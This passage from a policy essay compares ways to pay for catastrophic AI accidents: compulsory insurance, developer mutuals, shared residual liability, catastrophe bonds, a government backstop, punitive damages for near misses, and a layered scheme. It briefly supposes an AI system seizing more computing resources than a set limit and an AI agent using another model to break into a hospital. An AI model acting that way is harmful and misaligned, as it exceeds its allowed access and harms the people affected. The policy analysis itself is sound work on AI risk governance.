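Weil concedes that the price would not reflect extreme catastrophes. An insurer, like a developer, has limited assets and can be judgment-proof. If a $20 billion claim would bankrupt it, it has no financial reason to find out whether the accident might cost $1 trillion. He therefore limits his proposal to the harms that private capital can pay for, and wants public oversight of the rest.

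### Who should make the estimate?

The developer knows the most about its models but also gains the most from a low estimate. In the table at the start of this section, a developer that successfully argued for an exponent of 2 instead of 1.5 would cut the estimated one-in-10,000 loss by $12 billion. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) warns that checking the safety of frontier models is largely left to developers or evaluators under contract. It cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima, which found that the industry's governance encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge" about safety while they followed the formal procedures.

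Hiring a private auditor does not remove the conflict of interest, because a developer that can choose its auditor can look for a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire government-licensed auditors. Weil compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the companies whose securities they rated.

An insurer pays when its estimate is too low, up to the policy limit, which is an advantage over an auditor, but competition can weaken it. Schwarcz and Wolff report that cyber insurers kept their assessments light because brokers and customers might otherwise have gone elsewhere. A developer could also insure itself through a captive, an insurance company it owns. Trout expects the largest AI companies to do this if the law lets them, which would remove the advantage. Weil would require insurers to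 disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones.

A regulator can demand information from every developer and does not lose customers by being strict. But it may lack the expertise, and powerful companies may pressure it. The government's estimate of one reactor accident in 20,000 years shows that public bodies can be too optimistic as well. Jackson and colleagues recommend independent evaluation and institutions that keep risk models up to date, which would help a regulator question a developer's figures.

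Insurers and the regulator could divide the estimation by the size of the loss. For losses within the policy limit, insurers have the best incentive to estimate the probability, provided that they are independent of the developer and can inspect its records. Above the limit, the regulator would have to choose the exponent or the worst scenario, because nobody else would lose money by choosing badly. It should publish its choice and its reasons, and treat every developer the same unless there is evidence of a real difference between them. If a developer that disputed the exponent had to prove its own figure, the regulator's would stand whenever the evidence was inconclusive, which for the far tail would be nearly always.

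## What keeps developers careful, and who pays above the required amount?

An insurer pays for losses up to the policy limit, so it has a reason to watch how careful the developer is. The developer pays for losses above the limit until its money runs out, and victims bear the rest. A legislature therefore has to ask whether insurers would make developers safer, and who else could pay for losses above the limit.

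### Insurance for companies that can already pay

Trout tested whether frontier developers would be judgment-proof if they owed $20 billion in damages, the most cover he estimates any company can buy. Using figures from mid-2025, he concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, many start-ups could not, and OpenAI's position was unclear. He thought $20 billion might bankrupt Anthropic, which now has roughly $211 billion.

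Compulsory insurance does little to make the largest companies less judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages they owe), because they can already pay any loss that insurers would cover. The losses they cannot pay are too large for insurers as well. Insurance could still cover losses that smaller developers cannot pay themselves.

The result surprised Trout, who had earlier treated judgment-proofness as the industry's main problem. He now gives more weight to competition. A start-up that falls behind its rivals may lose its investors, and that danger is more vivid to its managers than a rare catastrophe. Safety research also costs money at the start, and competitors can copy the results. Trout doubts, though only on intuition, that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion.

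If he is right, a developer that put the required amount in escrow would protect victims but might be no more careful than before. An outside insurer could do more to make the developer careful, because it is not competing to develop AI and can refuse cover until the developer fixes a problem. Economic theory is less clear about whether escrow or insurance is better. According to research that Trout cites, requiring assets may work better when a company mainly controls the chance of an accident, and requiring insurance may work better when it mainly controls how much harm an accident does.

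### When insurers make their clients safer

The evidence from other industries is mixed. Trout cites a 2004 study of traffic deaths that found strong signs of moral hazard among insured drivers. But in a more recent American study, drivers who volunteered to let their insurer monitor them for a possible discount became 30% safer. These volunteers tended to be safer drivers to begin with, so reluctant drivers might not have improved as much.

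Studies of pollution insurance are closer to AI. Insurance sometimes seems to have made companies more careless about small, frequent pollution, but it seems to have made them more careful about large accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks. A likely reason is that insurers look more closely when a single claim could cause them a large loss. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more scrutiny than smaller ones.

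Insurers also limit moral hazard by leaving part of the loss with the client, usually through a deductible, an amount the client pays before the insurer pays anything. The policy limit has a similar effect because the client pays for losses above it. If a developer with $211 billion has $500 million of cover and no deductible, it still pays $500 million after a $1 billion accident and $19.5 billion after a $20 billion one. Insurance would therefore give such a developer little reason to become careless about large accidents.

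According to Trout, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil would prefer cover that begins only after the developer has spent all its own assets. This removes the moral hazard, because the insurer pays only what the developer could not have paid. But it can also leave the insurer with too little at stake. If the invented developer had $211 billion and bought $2 billion of cover on top, the insurer would pay only after the $1,000 billion accident. A fair premium would be $200,000 a year, which would pay for few inspections. If the same $2 billion covered the first losses instead, the insurer would expect to pay $12 million a year and would have more reason to send engineers.

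The type of insurer matters too. American Nuclear Insurers adjusts each plant's premium according to what its inspectors find, and it has no competitor that could copy its safety work and undercut its prices. Trout finds that most of the successful cases involve mutuals, insurers that their own customers own. An early one was the Philadelphia Contributionship, which Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752. It encouraged its members to build in brick, according to Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. (Dattani and Kvist founded the insurance start-up where Trout works.)

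In negligence cases, courts often judge a company by the normal practice of its industry, which can give insurers another reason to limit their clients' liability instead of preventing harm. An insurer that covers every developer might prefer to keep that standard low, since a better safety method could make all its clients look negligent for not using it. Trout therefore thinks compulsory insurance works better with strict liability, which does not depend on industry practice.

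### A narrow requirement with a high limit

One of the two laws Trout compares would require many AI companies to carry perhaps $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Under that law, he expects insurers to exclude catastrophes where allowed, wait for claims before studying the risk, and change little.

He prefers a law that applies to a few frontier developers and to named catastrophic risks, with at least about $2 billion of cover each. Insurers could not exclude attacks on infrastructure or weapons of mass destruction, and would need a high financial strength rating. Developers could not insure themselves through captives.

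The insurers Trout spoke to suggested that a few companies might sell several hundred million dollars of such cover, for 6% to 10% of the limit a year. At that rate, $500 million of cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, five to nine times what the invented developer's insurer would expect to pay out. Trout expects that nobody would sell cover much above $500 million.

He therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, and to threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly if the developers do not. A mutual could borrow its members' engineers, who understand the technology better than any insurer does. But it would have few members to share a loss. If five developers owned it equally, a $2 billion claim would cost each of them $400 million, probably when the accident had also frightened their customers and investors.

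Weil reaches a similar position by asking who should inspect developers. Under his July 2026 proposal, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, while insurers would judge the technology. Each policy would cover a developer's whole business for a year, but the insurer would reassess the risk if the developer began a new frontier training run, released a model's weights or found abilities beyond those it had tested. A developer that could not afford the premium might have to slow down or change course, and Weil sees this as the system working as intended.

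His historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing company founded in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who lost money if it approved dangerous electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, which could tempt it to be lenient, but buyers want honest tests because they are usually the ones a faulty product would hurt. Weil argues that this would not work for AI, because much of the harm would fall on people who aren't the developer's customers.

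CSIS disputes Weil's criticism of auditors that developers hire themselves. It points out that governments would license these auditors, and that two state schemes bar the auditors' staff from owning shares in the companies they inspect. It also argues that an insurer could use an auditor's findings and still have its own money at risk. CSIS's objection has some force, but Fathom, the non-profit that developed the licensed-auditor model, paid for the paper.

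### The worst accident barely changes the premium

Weil concedes that extreme risks hardly affect the premium, because insurers could not pay for them either. If the invented developer has $2 billion of cover and halves the chance of its $1,000 billion accident, the public saves an average of $50 million a year, but the insurer's expected payouts fall by only $100,000 a year, from $12 million.

Weil replies that the precautions that prevent insurable losses, such as better containment and closer monitoring of AI agents, also help prevent the worst losses. This is plausible for many safeguards, but not all. The safeguard from an earlier section, which stopped most small accidents but made the worst one ten times as likely, would cut the insurer's expected payment to $6.8 million a year. An insurer that looked only at its own claims would therefore reward the developer for installing it.

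This is why Weil wants public oversight as well as insurance. He and others have also suggested several ways to pay for losses above the insured layer.

### Making the other developers pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when one developer causes a catastrophe it cannot pay for, all the other frontier developers should pay the rest. This is similar to the nuclear scheme's assessments after an accident, but Friedman would divide the bill according to how risky each company is. A formula might use the computing power behind each company's models, the number of parameters in them and the company's revenue from AI.

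Suppose the hypothetical developer has $10 billion and four competitors have $100 billion each. After the $20 billion accident, the competitors would pay the missing $10 billion and victims would recover everything. After the $1,000 billion accident, the five companies' combined $410 billion would let victims recover 41% of their losses instead of 1%. But paying that much would bankrupt all five companies, including the four that had done nothing wrong.

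Friedman expects the threat of such bills to make developers watch each other. They might share safety tools, agree on common precautions and set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. He suggests exempting these agreements from competition law, although established developers could also use them to keep out rivals.

A developer might take more risks if its competitors had to pay for its accidents. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible company spend everything it has first. The company then loses exactly as much as it would have without the scheme, so the scheme does not make it more careless. The scheme also gives it no new reason to limit its largest accidents, because making them smaller would help only its competitors and the victims.

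The scheme depends on whether competitors can see and influence what a developer does. Nuclear operators run similar plants and do not compete for the same customers the way AI developers do. An AI developer might reasonably refuse to show a rival its unreleased models. Friedman's formula has a related weakness, because computing power and revenue measure a business's scale better than its care. A developer that installed an excellent safeguard without shrinking its models would owe the same share as before.

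Friedman also recognises that bankrupting a developer could do harm if a less scrupulous company then bought its technology. His alternatives include setting a fixed sum above which the other developers start to pay, and treating their payments as loans that the responsible company must repay. Neither helps victims who have no legal claim, because the shared liability begins only after a court finds one developer liable.

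### Selling the risk to investors

In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds for AI, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets. The developer pays them a yearly sum, much like an insurance premium. If a defined catastrophe happens, the investors lose their money and it pays for the damage. Otherwise, they get it back when the bond ends.

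Because the money is there from the start, victims do not have to rely on the developer staying solvent. The difficulty is the amount. Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year. For a new and poorly understood risk, they expect investors to demand four to six times that loss on top, so the yearly payment would be:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

Reti and Weil suppose that five developers each pay $10 million a year. Dividing the $50 million total by 14% and by 10% gives about $350 million to $500 million of collateral. Developers would pay five to seven dollars for every dollar they expected the bond to pay out. The larger amount of collateral would cover 2.5% of the invented developer's $20 billion accident and 0.05% of the $1,000 billion one. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, which would be under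 1% of the $1,000 billion loss.

The 2% is an assumption, and no record of AI catastrophes supports it. Reti also has a commercial interest in the idea, since his AI Frontiers profile lists him as head of a start-up that measures AI risk.

Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane rarely affects the rest of their savings. An AI catastrophe could crash technology shares on the same day that the bond failed, which is one reason investors might demand a higher payment. Reti and Weil suggest that some would protect themselves by betting against technology shares. They also argue that a lack of buyers at a plausible price would suggest that the risk was greater than developers or regulators assumed, though investors could also stay away because the bonds were unfamiliar or the payout rules were unclear.

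Rules for when a bond pays out are hard to write. If the bond pays only after a court awards damages, victims may wait years. If it pays when an AI system does something measurable, such as gaining access to more than a set amount of computing resources, the money arrives sooner, but it may be released after a harmless event or withheld after a different kind of disaster. A bond could also pay when losses across the industry exceed a set total. Nobody would have to prove which company was responsible, but a careless developer would share the cost of its failures with careful ones.

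Reti and Weil would reward care by adding a surcharge to each developer's payment, based on an independent index of its safety practices. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes a similar adjustment for present-day AI, based on a system's expected impact and how predictably it behaves. Either surcharge would be only as reliable as the index or measurements used to set it.

### A government guarantee

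After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers stopped selling affordable cover for terrorism. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the federal government shares the cost of very large terrorist losses. The Act caps total payments at $100 billion a year, a tenth of the hypothetical developer's largest loss. Weil suggests a similar arrangement for AI and notes that Congress could choose a different cap.

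CSIS also calls for a backstop modeled on the terrorism act, but its detailed recommendation follows the nuclear scheme. It cites a July 2026 report by insurers, AI developers and researchers, which warned that the terrorism act works as a subsidy and has encouraged carelessness. That report outlines about $500 million of private cover, then an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. CSIS would put federal money above both, so that insurers and developers would lose their own money first.

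CSIS wants Congress to prepare this backstop now but bring it in only after the government has collected data on AI incidents. It also wants the law to define a qualifying catastrophe and name an official to certify it. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017. They settled in January 2024, a day before the New Jersey Supreme Court was due to hear the case. An attack by an AI agent on computers in several countries could lead to similar disputes.

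A free government guarantee has value even if it never pays out. CSIS says a backstop that never had to pay would cost nothing, but that is true only of the government's cash. If the government promised to pay everything above $20 billion for the invented developer, taxpayers would take on an expected cost of $98 million a year, even though they would pay nothing in 9,999 years out of 10,000. The developer would also save nothing by making its worst accident smaller.

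*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge each developer a compulsory fee for this cover, based on the developer's risk. Experts, including the developers, would estimate that risk in surveys. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would encourage honesty by rewarding answers that are more common than the group predicted.

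For the invented developer, a fee equal to the expected cost would be $98 million a year. If the developer halved the chance of its worst accident, it would save $49 million, almost as much as the public gains. This is the most accurate incentive of any arrangement described so far, but the fee would be only as accurate as the survey. If the experts put the chance of the $1,000 billion accident at 1% instead of 0.01%, the fee would be $9.8 billion. The scoring method can reward people for saying what they believe, but their beliefs may still be wrong, and developers could still agree among themselves to give low answers.

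Governments can pay only so much too. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, according to both Weil and Friedman. Trout accepts that for existential risks, the fee would be a tax rather than insurance in any useful sense, and that it would discourage dangerous work and could pay for safety research.

### Damages for near misses

A court cannot collect $1 trillion from a developer after a catastrophe, but it might collect a few billion dollars after a near miss. Weil has argued since his earliest work on AI that courts should add punitive damages to ordinary compensation when a developer's conduct did limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe. Courts would set these damages so that developers had to take into account the losses they could never pay. He also makes this argument in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024).

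Suppose the invented developer has $211 billion. Its worst accident would leave $789 billion unpaid, or an average of $78.9 million a year. Suppose also that the weaknesses that could cause this accident have a 1% chance each year of causing a near miss that ends in court. Punitive damages of $7.89 billion per near miss, which the developer could afford, would then cost it an average of $78.9 million a year and give it a financial reason to fix the weaknesses before anything worse happened.

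This works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If the worst accident came without warning, there would be no earlier near miss to sue over. The court would also need to know the chance of the worst accident, which nobody can estimate well. If it decided that chance was 1% instead of 0.01%, the right award would be $789 billion, which the developer could not pay.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003, the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times the ordinary damages. If a near miss did $50 million of harm, that ratio would allow about $450 million in punitive damages, far less than $7.89 billion.

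Large awards would also give developers a reason to hide near misses. The incident database that CSIS recommends depends on developers having a reason to report them. It would copy an American system in which pilots file tens of thousands of reports a year, partly because reporting gives them some protection from punishment. Illinois now requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, which would make concealment riskier. A legislature that wanted both reports and damages would probably need to punish concealment more heavily than the near miss.

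Punitive damages also normally go to whoever sued. They would discourage carelessness but leave no money for the victims of a later catastrophe unless the law put some of the award into a fund.

### Combining the three measures

A legislature could use a different measure for each layer of loss. None of these authors proposes the combination below, which is an inference from each measure's strengths and weaknesses. The layers that CSIS describes are the closest to it.

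The compulsory insurance would be a fixed sum, so insurers would not have to estimate the worst accident. Trout thinks they might sell up to about $500 million of coverage, and the legislature could raise the required sum as the market grew.

Above the required amount, developers would pay into a common pool in proportion to their expected shortfalls. Suppose the pool needs $30 billion and five developers have expected shortfalls that add up to $100 billion. The hypothetical developer, with an expected shortfall of $24.4 billion, would pay 24.4% of the bill, or $7.3 billion. If it halves the cost of its worst accident, its expected shortfall falls to $14.4 billion and the total to $90 billion. Its share would then fall to 16%, or $4.8 billion, while its insurance premium would hardly change.

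Expected shortfall is more useful for dividing the pool among developers than for setting required amounts, because the regulator has to judge only how the developers compare. If the regulator overestimated every developer's losses by a factor of ten, the required amounts would all be ten times too high, but the shares of the pool would be the same. For the same reason, the pool would not grow if all the developers became more dangerous together, so the legislature would have to review the total.

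The table shows who would pay if the invented developer had $10 billion left after contributing to the pool and had to spend that money before the pool paid anything.

| Accident | Insurer pays | Developer pays | Pool pays | Left for the government or the victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $20 billion | $0.5 billion | $10 billion | $9.5 billion | $0 |
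| $1,000 billion | $0.5 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion | $959.5 billion |

For the last row, and for accidents that kill too many people for money to help, the law could limit the activity itself by barring developers from training or releasing a model unless the chance of such an accident was below a stated probability. The main fault of a probability threshold is that it ignores the size of the losses beyond it. That matters less here, because all of these accidents are unacceptable and a developer could not pay to exceed the limit. Launch regulation already combines safety limits with insurance in a similar way.

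### Objections to the combination

New companies would find the insurance expensive. If the annual premium were 6% to 10% of the cover, insuring for $500 million would cost a start-up with $200 million between 15% and 25% of its money every year. Trout suggests that smaller developers could carry less cover in proportion to their activity. But a small company that released the weights of a very capable model might cause as much harm as a large one, so a discount based on size alone could exempt some of the most dangerous work. Weil answers that a company that cannot afford the premium should slow down. This is convincing only if the premium reflects danger, and an insurer might charge a new company more simply because it knows less about it.

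Careful developers would object to paying for careless ones, and it may be unclear who was careless. If an agent built on one company's model used another company's model to break into a hospital, each developer could blame the other for years. The pool could pay the hospital first and recover the money from whichever company a court found responsible, much as Friedman suggests with loans. That would help victims, but the other developers would still have to cover whatever the responsible company could not repay.

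Every developer would also have a reason to dispute its estimate. In the example, a developer would save $2.5 billion by persuading the regulator that its worst accident would cost half as much, whether or not that is true. It could not reduce its share by splitting into several companies. Using the same list of disasters for every developer would leave less to dispute, and rivals would have a reason to expose false claims because they would pay whatever another developer avoided. But all developers would gain from persuading the legislature to make the pool smaller.

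The limit on the activity would be the hardest part to enforce. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the experts' highest figure implied that each of five developers had roughly a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. If the law allowed a yearly chance of one in 10,000, that estimate would put every developer at about 100 times the limit and the regulator would have to stop them all, but if the regulator accepted each developer's own lower figure, it might stop none of them. A workable law would probably have to name the safeguards a developer must have before it trains or releases a model, and use the probability only as a guide to how strict those safeguards should be.
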